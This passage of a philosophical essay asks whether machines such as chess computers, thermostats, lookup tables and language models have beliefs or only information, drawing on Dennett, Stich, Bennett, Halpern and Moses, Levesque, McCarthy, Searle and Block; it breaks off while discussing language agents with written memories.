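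Dennett can reply that it matters what we ascribe the information to. In *Content and Consciousness* he had distinguished the personal level, at which we explain what people do, from the sub-personal level, at which we explain how their parts work. A part of the visual system has the information about the dots, but the person does not. The chess player ascribes information to the whole computer and predicts what it will do. This is a good answer to Harman's examples, but it does not settle whether the computer is more like a person or a part of one.

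Suppose the chess program ran unnoticed in some part of a woman's brain, keeping its own record of her games and giving her a sudden urge to make a certain move whenever it was her turn. If she could not report the entry that placed the black rook on b7, or use it for anything except producing these urges, it would be subdoxastic by Stich's standard. Yet the entry would be the same as the one in the computer and would lead to the same move. In the woman, the entry is isolated from her thousands of beliefs about other things. The computer represents only chess, so it has no such beliefs for the entry to be isolated from. Its entry combines freely with the positions of the other nine pieces, but cannot support conclusions about any other subject. The record is therefore as integrated as it could be in such a narrow system, but far less integrated than a human belief.

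### Does belief need consciousness?

The computer also raises the question of what kind of access a belief requires. For Stich, normal access includes both the ability to report a belief and a conscious experience of having it in mind. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, argues that people often confuse two such features, which he calls access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for rationally guiding speech and action, and phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. A chess program that could print out its record on request and use the same entries to choose moves would have something like access, whether or not it had any experience.

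Stich suspected that access to consciousness and inferential integration have a common cause, but admitted that he did not know what it was. A blog post also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* tests his proposal by separating them. In its example, someone is consciously disposed to judge that a principle of grammar is true and believes that if it is true, Chomsky is mistaken, but is not disposed to conclude that he is. It seems natural to say that this person believes the principle and has failed to draw the inference. If so, belief does not strictly require integration. The chess computer may be the opposite case, with integration inside its small world but no consciousness. People who think consciousness is essential to belief will deny that the computer believes anything, however it uses its record.

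Stich also suggests that a state represents the information that *p* if it resembles the belief that *p* in some interesting respect, such as what causes it, what we could infer from it or what else it brings about. This supports Dennett's claim that the computer's information is an "analogue of belief". But it also weakens his case, because resemblance comes in degrees and the state that measures the displacement of the dots resembles a belief too. On Stich's account, we cannot tell how small the step is from "information" to "belief" until we know how close the resemblance is.

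### Registration and the variety of behaviour

In *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976), Bennett also separated belief from a more basic informational state, which he called registration. A system can register how things are and act accordingly, but its registrations count as beliefs only if it has further capacities, such as the ability to learn.

For example, a chess program that lost a rook every time the operator's pen slipped, and never changed its methods, might register that the black rook was on b7 without believing it. Another program might learn from these losses to ask the operator for confirmation whenever a strong opponent seemed to have left the back row unguarded. This program would be closer to having beliefs because it would treat its record as something that could be wrong. But the ability to learn may not be necessary for every belief. Someone who can no longer learn anything new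 because her memory has failed still believes that her name is Ann. A defender of Bennett could answer that she acquired this belief by learning, when she was still able to.

Bennett proposes another requirement, the unity condition. We may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so brings together cases that would otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat fails this condition because it closes a switch whenever the temperature falls below 65 degrees, and that leaves no variety for beliefs and desires to unify. The same is true of a sea animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. A simple rule connecting one kind of stimulus with one kind of movement covers everything it does.

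Other animals look for food in many ways, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells. No single stimulus or movement is common to all these cases, but in each one the animal could do something to get food, and did it. This pattern also lets us make predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow."

Animals make mistakes, so Bennett adjusts the condition. The environment only has to resemble, to the animal's senses, one in which its behaviour would get it food. If an animal that eats flies snaps at a windblown piece of bark the size and shape of a fly, the snap still belongs in the same class as its successful attempts to get food.

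The chess computer does well by this standard. The positions in which it can give checkmate share no single arrangement of pieces, and the mating moves are just as varied. Its information about one rook meets the standard less well, because every entry for b7 comes from the same kind of touch with the same pen. But the computer's response to the entry varies with the position. The entry makes rook to e8 a good move in the endgame, and in another position it might lead the computer to defend a pawn or offer an exchange. Bennett accepts that unity is a matter of degree, but he thinks some things have too little of it to count at all, and that this may be why people dislike talk of what thermostats believe.

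### What a processor knows

Computer scientists say that a machine knows its message has arrived once it receives an acknowledgement. Halpern and Moses (1990) gave this use of "knows" an exact meaning in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. Each processor has a local state, which includes the contents of its memory. A global state covers all the processors and whatever else is relevant. On one version of their definition, a processor knows a fact if the fact holds in every global state compatible with the processor's local state.

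Suppose that the operator's pen belongs to a terminal with its own processor, A. When he touches b7 or b8, A stores the square and sends one message naming it to the chess computer, B. The message may get lost. Once the time for it to arrive has passed, there are four possible global states:

| Global state | Square in A's memory | Square in B's memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b7 | b7 |
| 2 | b7 | None |
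| 3 | b8 | b8 |
| 4 | b8 | None |

State 1 is the only global state in which B has b7 in its memory, so in that state B knows that the operator touched b7. A knows this too, because the operator touched b7 in both states compatible with A's memory. But A does not know that B received the message, since A's memory would be the same if the message had been lost. In state 2, B does not know which square the operator touched, because its memory is also empty in state 4. B does know that A knows which square it was, since A knows this in all four states.

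If B sent an acknowledgement and it arrived, A would know that B had the message, but B would not know that A knew this. Each further message that arrives adds only one more level of knowledge about what the other knows. Halpern and Moses apply this to two generals who can win only by attacking together and who communicate by a messenger the enemy may capture. They prove that if neither general will attack without being certain that the other will, neither will ever attack, however many messages get through.

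To prove that a processor cannot act correctly, it is best to count it as knowing everything that follows from its complete history, because if it could not act correctly even with all that knowledge, it could not act correctly at all. But this definition of knowledge does not require the processor to have any access to what it is said to know.

A processor can know something without storing an entry for it. Suppose the operator touches either b7 or b8, and A sends B a message only when he touches b7. If messages always arrive, B's memory stays empty only when he touches b8. B then knows that he touched b8, although it has no entry for b8.

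The processor also does not have to work anything out. Suppose A sends B the number 8,633, which is 89 × 97. Because this is a truth of arithmetic, it holds in every global state, so B knows the factors even if it cannot divide. If the number had a thousand digits, B would know its factors even if no computer on Earth could find them. Halpern and Moses point out that a processor whose view is the same in every situation would still know every fact that holds in all of them. So a machine with only one possible state would know all the theorems of mathematics.

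Halpern and Moses acknowledge that a processor may not be "aware" of the knowledge they ascribe to it. They don't think there is a single correct definition of knowledge. They suggest that for some purposes it might be better to say that a processor knows only what appears explicitly in its database. Where knowledge is supposed to match what a processor can do, the definition may have to take its computing power into account.

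The main definition also excludes false information, as Floridi's logic of being informed does. As with Dretske's definition, if we count the operator's slips as possible, B never knows where the rook is, and if we do not, we leave out the game that the computer lost. To allow for error, Halpern and Moses also describe a broader kind of interpretation, which lists what each processor "believes", whether or not it is true. They require only that the list be the same whenever the processor's history is the same. We could therefore list the belief that the rook is on b7, but we could just as well list the belief that it is on c3. Such an interpretation does not explain why a processor has one false belief and not another.

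### Explicit and implicit belief

To predict a chess computer's moves, an opponent must assume that it draws some of the conclusions that follow from its information, but not all of them. Dennett argues that there is no point in supposing that a system believes *p*, *q* and *r* unless we also suppose that it believes what follows from them. Otherwise we could never rule out its doing something "utterly stupid". The spectator who knows that the computer has the black rook recorded on b7 predicts rook to e8 only because he expects the computer to discover that this move is checkmate. But Dennett adds that no actual system draws every conclusion, and that we learn from experience which ones a system misses. If a program looks only two moves ahead, its opponent will expect it to find a checkmate in one move but not in ten.

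In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984), Hector Levesque distinguished two kinds of belief. He thought the idealised believer of the standard logics of belief, which go back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, was a poor model for computers that store and use knowledge, because a computer that already believed everything that followed from its data would have nothing left to compute. In his logic, a system's explicit beliefs are those it actively holds to be true. Its implicit beliefs also include everything that follows from these, so there are infinitely many.

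In the standard logics, an agent believes whatever is true in all the possible worlds that fit its beliefs. Each world makes every sentence either true or false. For explicit belief, Levesque replaced worlds with what he called situations, which may leave a sentence without a truth value or make it both true and false. Suppose that a computer explicitly believes these two sentences:

- *p*: the black rook is on b7.
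- If *p*, then *q*, where *q* is the sentence "Rook to e8 is checkmate."

Suppose a computer explicitly believes two sentences, *p* and "if *p* then *q*", and the second counts as true whenever *p* is false or *q* is true. In a situation that makes *p* both true and false, both sentences are true, but *q* need not be. The computer can therefore explicitly believe both sentences without explicitly believing *q*. It still believes *q* implicitly, because no possible world makes *p* both true and false, so *q* is true in every possible world that fits the computer's beliefs.

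This gives the desired result in a strange way, since a program that overlooks a checkmate has failed to do the calculation, not allowed for the rook's being both on b7 and not on b7. Levesque's logic also implies that if the computer explicitly believes that the rook is on b7, it explicitly believes that the rook is on b7 or the canal is deep, even though it has no information about canals. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985) extends Levesque's logic to several agents and proposes another logic that deals with this problem. In that logic, roughly, an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs that involve it.

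The opponent wants to know what the program can work out in the time it has, so neither of Levesque's two kinds of belief is quite what the opponent ascribes to it. Before the program starts calculating, its explicit beliefs may not include that rook to e8 is checkmate, while its implicit beliefs already include the best move in every position. Levesque's logic also assumes that the system has some explicit beliefs, so it does not explain what the sheik would have to do to turn the contents of his encyclopaedia into his own beliefs.

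### Grades of possession

These accounts place belief, or knowledge, at different points between carrying information and fully understanding it. A system can reach a later grade in the table without passing through every earlier one. B can know something from silence without having stored it, and the computer uses a false record, which therefore carries no information in Dretske's sense.

| Grade | What it requires | Example | Who places belief or knowledge here | Does Dennett's small step survive? |
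|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried | The system would not be in this state if the content were false. | B and the factors of 8,633 | Halpern and Moses place knowledge here for their proofs. Levesque's implicit beliefs are similar, but can be false. | No. An opponent who ascribed everything at this grade would expect perfect play. |
| Stored | The system contains something with that content. | The sheik's encyclopaedia | Halpern and Moses mention a definition of knowledge based on a processor's database. | No. Dennett himself says that storage is too weak. |
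| Accessible | The system can retrieve the content when it needs it. | Your mother's maiden name, before anyone asks for it | Levesque's explicit beliefs fit best here. | Only if the system would treat the content as true, and not merely suppose it. |
| Used | The content guides what the system does, as an account of how things are. | The record of the rook on b7 | Dennett and Harman place belief here. Bennett calls it registration. | Yes, if we ascribe the information to the whole system and not to a part of it. |
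| Integrated | The content can combine with almost any other, for almost any purpose. | The linguist's belief in a rule of grammar | Stich places belief here and also requires conscious access. Bennett's demand for learning comes close. | Only in part. The computer's record is integrated within chess, but the computer has nothing outside chess to connect it with. |

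## Does successful prediction show that the beliefs are real?

In 1971 Dennett left open whether a chess computer really has beliefs, and claimed only that its opponent does well to ascribe them to it. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy went further and argued that we may ascribe beliefs to most problem-solving machines, and even to machines as simple as thermostats.

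### When may we say that a machine believes something?

McCarthy holds that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considers the ascription useful when it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He thinks such ascriptions are most straightforward for machines we understand completely, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we hardly know.

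Anyone with the listing of a program could in principle predict what it will do by simulating it, without ascribing beliefs to it. McCarthy gives several reasons to ascribe them anyway. We cannot tell from the listing what state the program is in at a given moment, and a simulation of the program and its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. Ascribing beliefs may also let us draw general conclusions about the program that no finite number of simulations could establish.

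He also thought that ascribing beliefs could help people repair systems. Suppose a computer that many people share fails to run one user's program. The person who has to fix it may not have written the system, but she can ask whether it believes that the user doesn't want to run anything, that he has just had a turn, or that he has used up his quota. She can often test these hypotheses while knowing surprisingly little about the code. Once she has found the false belief, she needs only enough detail to see how the system represents it and what caused it.

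McCarthy's thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree colder than the setting and off when it is a degree warmer. In between, it leaves the heating as it is. He ascribes to it the goal that the room should be OK and three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. It has no beliefs about whether the heating is on, who won the battle of Waterloo or what it believes. Nor does it need to understand the concept "too cold", since the structure of that sentence belongs to our language. (Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes the philosopher John Searle's account of asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed and getting much the same list in reply.)

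McCarthy admits that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he chose the example partly to provoke people who think such talk is sloppy. But he found the vocabulary useful when his house was too hot upstairs. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. In fact, a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water and "couldn't" because a valve was stuck. Either kind of fault would have overheated the house, but this vocabulary distinguishes a wrong reading from a broken valve.

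### McCarthy's two kinds of definition

McCarthy answers the objection that "believes" is too vague to describe machines by arguing that some concepts are exact within a theory and lose their meaning outside it. For example, two ski instructors disagree about whether a student fell because he didn't bend his knees or because he had his weight on the wrong ski. After watching a film, they agree that it was his knees. Their shared theory of skiing lets them settle this without working out what the rest of the world would have been like if he had bent them.

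McCarthy calls this a definition relative to an approximate theory. Let *T* be a detailed theory whose state *s* includes every voltage in a chess computer, and let *T*′ be an approximate theory whose state *s*′ includes only the computer's beliefs and goals. We write atp(*s*, *T*′) if *T*′ applies when the detailed state is *s*, and corr(*s*, *s*′) if *s*′ corresponds to *s*. McCarthy then requires that

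∀*s* (atp(*s*, *T*′) → ∃*s*′ corr(*s*, *s*′))

∀*s* ∀*s*′ (corr(*s*, *s*′) → *f*(*s*) = *f*′(*s*′)).

According to the upper formula, whenever the approximate theory *T*′ applies, some state of belief corresponds to the state of the circuits. *T*′ no longer applies if someone unplugs the computer. According to the lower formula, while *T*′ applies, the two theories agree about certain quantities, such as *f*, the computer's next move, so the move that we work out from the beliefs and goals must be the move that the voltages produce.

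We can also use the approximate theory to answer questions that have no natural translation into the detailed one. One example is whether the computer would have played rook to e8 if it had believed that the black rook was on b8. In *T*′ we change that belief, keep the other beliefs and the goal the same, and conclude that the computer would have made a quiet move. In *T* the computer could have come to have that belief in countless ways, some of which would have changed other things too.

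McCarthy's other proposal concerns how to judge a whole set of ascriptions. Let *B*(*s*, *p*) mean that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. For a machine that we understand, such as the thermostat, we can simply list which sentences go with which states. McCarthy thinks that no formula of this kind could cover every machine in every environment. So he introduces a predicate that applies to other predicates: β(*W*, *M*, *B*) means that *B* is a good account of what the machine *M* believes in the world *W*. He calls this a second-order structural definition, "second-order" because it is about predicates and "structural" because *B* assigns beliefs to the machine's internal states. A good account may well ascribe false beliefs. What matters is how far it meets conditions such as these:

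- The machine believes the obvious consequences of some of its beliefs.
- Its beliefs change at a reasonable pace, through inference, observation or messages.
- They are as consistent as possible.
- The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- It believes what it asserts, unless we ascribe to it a goal that involves lying.
- We ascribe no more beliefs than we need to explain its behaviour and its internal changes, so stones have none.

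Several accounts might meet these conditions. McCarthy therefore counts a machine as believing *p* only if every reasonably good account agrees that it does, but he doubts that radically different accounts will often meet them. He compares the problem to breaking a cipher. In *Small Intentional Systems* (1979) he observes that thirty or forty letters are typically enough to solve a cipher that replaces each letter with another. He mentions one famous exception, a French text about a prisoner who had said nothing, which could be deciphered as saying either that he was dead (*mort*) or that he was strong (*fort*).

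On this comparison, a thermostat is a very short text. Dennett points out in *True Believers* that the same control device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if we attached it to something else, so nothing inside it makes its states about heat. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise people shivering, enough geography to work out that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without changes inside it, until in practice only one interpretation fits. Dennett sees no point at which real representation suddenly begins. The chess computer is somewhere in the middle, because its record is far richer than a thermostat's but would fit any other game with the same structure.

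### Is the intentional stance a kind of design stance?

McCarthy (1979), in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, suggests that the intentional stance may be an example of the design stance. When we say that the stomach digests food, we treat evolution as its designer. Similarly, he thinks a system with limited senses and computing power must be intentional in its design to achieve its goals. He adds that we need not resort to physics when a system malfunctions. We can notice that an alarm clock is running slow and predict when it will ring, without knowing whether it contains gears or transistors. Similarly, we can often predict a person's mistakes from a false belief, or from her stubborn pursuit of a subgoal that conflicts with her main goal.

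If McCarthy is right, saying that the computer believes the rook is on b7 is a very abstract way of describing how the computer works. Stich (2011) explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, that Dennett did not intend belief ascriptions to be understood this way. Dennett imagined Ruth and Sally, two robot copies of a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's, while Sally produces the same actions with a quite different program. From the intentional stance, all three have the same beliefs, so ascribing a belief to any of them implies nothing about which program she runs.

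McCarthy also thought that Dennett had credited chess programs with too much. Their beliefs were almost always about particular positions rather than chess in general. No program in 1979 could represent the thought that Black had a weak pawn on a certain square and that White might be able to cramp Black's position by putting pressure on it. An opponent who expected a program to act on such a thought would have been wrong.

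### Searle's room

Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that a system could answer questions exactly as someone who understood them would, and still understand nothing. He imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass other symbols back. He does not know that the people outside call their symbols a story and some questions, and call his the answers.

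The story might be about a man who is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. When someone asks in Chinese whether the man ate the hamburger, the room outputs the Chinese for "no". Someone outside could have predicted this answer by assuming that whoever was answering understood the story. The prediction would have been right, even though Searle, inside the room, did not know that the story mentioned a hamburger.

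Some researchers replied that the man is one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand a word. McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, compares the man to Mr Hyde and the process he carries out to Dr Jekyll, the two characters who share a body in Stevenson's story. McCarthy contends that the process understands Chinese even though the man does not, provided the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

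In his answer, Searle assumes that if he doesn't understand Chinese, then nothing inside him does. This is questionable, because a person's visual system can use information that the person doesn't have, such as information about the displacement of dots. The example leaves McCarthy's view possible, but it doesn't show that a process of matching shapes understands anything.

Searle has a different objection about thermostats. He thinks we say they perceive the temperature because our tools serve our purposes, so we naturally describe them in terms that literally apply only to us ("in artifacts we extend our own intentionality"). If we took this talk literally, he objects, the word "belief" would no longer distinguish things with minds from things without them, which is a distinction a theory of the mind is supposed to explain.

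McCarthy replies that we should ascribe beliefs to a system only where doing so is the best way to express what someone knows about it. He never meant that all machinery, including light switches and telephones, has beliefs. His example is explaining to a child that a candle held under the thermostat will trick it into believing that the room is too hot, so that it shuts the furnace off. The child can use this explanation because she already understands what tricking someone means. McCarthy compares thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system to count a single object, but the system is easier to understand if it starts with those numbers.

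The comparison works only if thermostats and people belong to one series. Searle denies that they do. He says that a computer has no understanding at all, whereas he has a partial understanding of German. He could also accept everything McCarthy says about the child, since a metaphor can help her predict correctly too. Searle holds that the chess computer's record has only derived intentionality, because it is about a rook only for the people who interpret it. Dennett replies, using the example of the coin detector, that our own states get their content in a similar way from natural selection.

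### What the thermostat lacks

Bennett has another reason to exclude the thermostat, which does not depend on where content comes from. Chemistry explains an animal's movements more deeply and generally than beliefs and desires do, so he asks why we should ever appeal to beliefs and desires instead. One possible answer is that we don't know the chemistry. Another is that we need no justification, because we are free to look at an animal however we like. Bennett thinks Dennett sometimes relies on one of these answers and often sounds as if he relied on the other, but neither would exclude the thermostat.

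Bennett's own justification is the unity condition, which a thermostat fails because its behaviour is too uniform for beliefs and desires to unify anything. McCarthy's partial answer is that thermostats measure and represent temperature in many different ways, while the beliefs he ascribes to them stay the same. So the beliefs do unify different kinds of thermostat. But the description "turns the heating on when the room is too cold" unifies them just as well without mentioning beliefs.

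McCarthy also thought it would be awkward to let a householder take the intentional stance towards her thermostat and then forbid it once she had studied how it worked. This counts against justifying the stance by ignorance, but not against Bennett's condition, which concerns the variety in a system's behaviour. That variety stays the same however much the householder learns. By that standard, she could only ever speak of her thermostat's beliefs as a figure of speech, whereas someone playing against a chess computer can speak of its beliefs as more than that, even if he wrote the program.

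### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block defends the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. Two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in that processing.

Block's best-known example is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up replies in a table. Its programmers have listed every conversation that could take place within a certain time and chosen a sensible reply at each point. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the reply. Block concludes that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and that its replies show only the programmers' intelligence.

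A chess machine could work in the same way, with a table that lists a good move for every position. After the operator's slip, it would find the entry for the position with the black rook on b7 and play rook to e8. The spectator who knew about the slip would predict this as easily as before, even though the machine would not try out any moves or check whether Black had a reply.

Dennett replies that such tables quickly become impossible to build. If a person could choose among only 1,000 remarks at each turn, the machine would need 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, entries just for its tenth reply. In *True Believers*, Dennett uses this kind of growth to argue that the test of prediction is stricter than it seems. Making a system handle ten per cent more inputs, or recognise ten per cent more words, tends to make it many times more complex inside. The brain is finite and compact, so it must represent things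 efficiently. Anything else that we could predict as reliably, over as wide a range of situations, would presumably have to do so too.

This makes successful prediction good evidence that a system is more than a table. Block could accept that, since his machine only has to be possible in principle. But Dennett also claims that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance, so the table would be a believer if anyone could build it. To avoid that conclusion, Dennett would have to add a condition about what happens inside the system.

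### The boy at the lemonade stand

Stich objects to the ideal of rationality in Dennett's account. If a boy selling lemonade gives you two cents too little in change, Dennett's approach suggests that you should first look for a false belief or an unexpected desire. Perhaps the boy believes a quarter is worth 23 cents, or wants to cheat you. Stich says our first thought would be that the boy isn't very good at sums. Similarly, an astronaut may set his controls wrongly because he forgets to allow for an asteroid he can see through the window. If believers by definition believed everything that followed from their beliefs, these explanations would make no sense, and neither would the work of psychologists who study errors in reasoning.

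Dennett could reply that evolution has made creatures nearly rational. Stich answers that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that gets sick once and then believes every similar food is poisonous may be safer even if most of its beliefs about food are false.

Another possible solution is to describe imperfect believers, each with its own limits of memory and reasoning. Dennett had misgivings about this, and compared fixing a permissible level of error to adding a rule to chess that a game with up to *k* illegal moves is still legal. He later granted that we learn from experience how people tend to go wrong, but insisted that we add this knowledge to a basic framework of what it would be rational to think and do.

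Stich thinks we measure other people against ourselves rather than against an ideal. When we say that someone believes *p*, we mean that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say *p* sincerely. This explains why we find ordinary mistakes easy to accept and bizarre ones hard. For example, we find it hard to accept that a man memorised the instruction to evacuate the building when a red light flashed, saw the light, was paying attention, and did not think of ordering an evacuation.

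The chess computer is an awkward case for Stich's account because its opponents predict it well, even though its mistakes and methods are often unlike ours. But Stich says that how similar its states must be to ours depends on the purposes of the conversation. A state that resembles ours only in its effect on the next move may be similar enough for a game of chess, but not for most other purposes.

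Stich also rejects the idea that beliefs are only devices for calculation, which need not correspond to anything inside a person. Dennett had conceded that we would have to revise our opinions if some of the people around us turned out to be puppets controlled remotely by Martians. Stich asks why this should matter if predictability is enough, since the puppets would be as predictable as before. One could reply that we were right to infer a believer from our successful predictions but wrong about where it was, as when a player hides inside a supposed chess machine. But on that reply, too, whether the puppets themselves have beliefs depends on what produces their behaviour.

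### Patterns that a physicist could miss

In *True Believers*, Dennett says that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon" and doesn't exist only in an observer's interpretation, but that we can discern it only by using the intentional strategy. Although we can choose whether to use the strategy, how well it works is a matter of fact.

Ascribing beliefs and desires must also let us predict something we did not already know. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and so predict that it will not move. But we already knew it would not move, and chose the belief and the desire to fit that fact.

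Dennett developed a harder test from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians who are brilliant physicists can predict everything people do by tracking particles. When they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. Dennett argues that they would still miss something if they did not see that the broker could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. In another example, a woman learns by telephone that her husband is driving home with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive within the hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. To predict the same thing, a Martian has to calculate the whole journey, including the moment when the car brakes to avoid a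 collision.

McCarthy made a similar point with the game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. An off cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. An on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. John Conway, the mathematician who invented these rules, and Bill Gosper showed that patterns in the grid can work as computers. McCarthy imagined robots, built from such patterns, that know the rules and the starting position exactly. They could not simulate their world fast enough to catch up with the present, so he claimed that a successful robot would have to use the other robots' beliefs and goals to predict what they will do.

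Dennett used Life again in *Real Patterns* (1991) and said more exactly what makes a pattern real. A pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Suppose a chess computer typically has 36 legal moves, of which six are sensible given its goal and its record, and it always plays one of the six. Recording a move from the full list takes log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits, and recording it from the sensible moves takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Over 40 moves this saves about 103 bits. The description must also include the method for finding sensible moves, but only once, however many games we record. If the computer sometimes plays a foolish move, we have to list the exceptions, but the pattern still exists as long as the whole description is shorter than the complete list.

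This explains how beliefs can be objective even though the predictions that rely on them are imperfect. It also allows two different accounts of someone's beliefs to work equally well, in which case Dennett says there is no further fact about which is correct. He distinguishes the pattern in a person's behaviour from a possible second pattern in the brain, in which each belief would correspond to a separate state with a matching structure. He thinks some version of this second pattern probably exists, but that we can be certain of the pattern in behaviour without it.

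Dennett can answer the charge that the computer's beliefs are only a convenient fiction. His reply does not meet Block's objection, because a machine that looked up its moves in a large enough table would show exactly the same pattern of behavior as one that worked them out.

### Do the objections apply to information as well?

Searle, one of these critics, does not support the view that the computer has information but no beliefs. In the locked room he has neither information nor beliefs about the hamburger, and the symbols are about a restaurant only for the people outside. If his argument works, it rules out information in every sense that involves understanding. It does not rule out natural information, because a thermostat's reading depends on the temperature whether or not anyone interprets it.

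Bennett's condition also applies to both "information" and "belief". If one rule connects the temperature with the switch, "it has the information that the room is cold" explains no more than "it believes that the room is cold". The lookup table raises the same difficulty for both words. It has a separate entry for each complete position, so no part of an entry needs to represent the black rook and combine with what the machine has recorded about the other pieces. If this prevents the machine from believing that the rook is on b7, it is hard to see how the machine could possess that information in any sense stronger than storing it. Saying that the boy has the information that a quarter is worth 25 cents does not help with his arithmetic either, because we would still wrongly expect him to give the right change.

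Searle's complaint about the thermostat is specifically about belief. We expect the word "belief" to distinguish things with minds, but few people expect this of "information", so saying that a thermostat has information commits us to little.

Responsibility also seems to depend on belief. Stich describes an engineer, Oscar, whose job was to stop dangerous operations at a factory. His data implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a warning, but nobody could have known that the data implied it until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months after an explosion at the factory. An inquiry could say that the information had been in Oscar's data all along, but could not blame him for failing to act on it, because he did not believe the equation and had no way of working it out.

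## Do language models believe the information stored in them?

A language model predicts how a text will continue. It splits the text into short pieces and turns each piece into a long list of numbers. It then recalculates these lists in a series of steps called layers, where the lists for later pieces incorporate information from earlier ones. The model uses the last list to calculate how likely each possible next piece is. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. These calculations depend on billions of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts real texts better, which is how they come to store facts such as the location of New Orleans. A model can also receive facts in its prompt, the text it has to continue, but these affect only its reply to that text because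 answering people does not normally change the weights.

A programmer cannot look up what a language model has stored about New Orleans the way she could look up the black rook's position in a chess program, because nobody wrote an entry for New Orleans. She has to infer it from what the model writes or from the activity inside it.

### Library or librarian?

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written and have no ideas of their own. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this view bibliotechnism. It implies that a model's words have meaning only because they derive from human writing, as a photocopy's words do. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied, the copy still refers to Shakespeare because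 the biographer's words did.

An obvious objection to the bibliotechnists is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald reply by imagining a program that takes a sentence and replaces each name with another from a collection of human writing. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false, but it has meaning because both the name and the sentence structure come from people. A program that drew single words at random could print the same sentence by chance, but they think the sentence would then mean no more than marks the wind had made in sand. Language models learned to write intelligible text from intelligible text, so they are closer to the program that swaps names. If this is right, a false sentence from a model doesn't show that anything has a false belief.

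Bibliotechnism has more trouble with new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the model cannot have copied the reference from anyone.

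Perhaps some person's intentions connect the name with Robespierre all the same. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training might supply the connection. But a model without such training could probably do the task too.
- Its developers might have intended its words to refer, as the maker of a thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature, including ones nobody has thought of. But two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's model wrote meaningful text.
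- The user might intend the name to refer to whoever fits the description. But a random process could have produced the same prompt.
- Readers might give the name its reference by how they understand it. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising suggestion, but readers could also understand the marks in the sand.

It is simpler to say that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre and draws on its beliefs about him. This also lets us predict that the model would answer 1794 if we asked when Marion Starlight died. Dennett and McCarthy hold different forms of interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if ascribing them explains its behaviour well enough. On this view, the example is evidence that models have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that anyone who thinks this view might be right should become more confident that models have beliefs.

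The example shows more than storage, because the model applied information about Robespierre under a name that was new to it. It doesn't show how reliably models can do this, since Lederman and Mahowald assume success for the sake of argument. It also doesn't show that the model takes the information to be true. The model could presumably write the same kind of riddle about Sherlock Holmes, and the explanation would be just as good, but nobody would conclude that it believed Holmes had lived in Baker Street.

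### Agents with written memories

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents are the best candidates for having beliefs. These are language models with written memories, such as the characters in Smallville. The program that runs Smallville keeps a file of memories for each character and adds whatever the character observes. When the file gets long, the program prompts the model to judge how important each memory is and which ones matter now. The model then draws general conclusions from these memories and plans the character's day, and the program adds the plan to the file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a character believes something when its file contains a sentence with that content.

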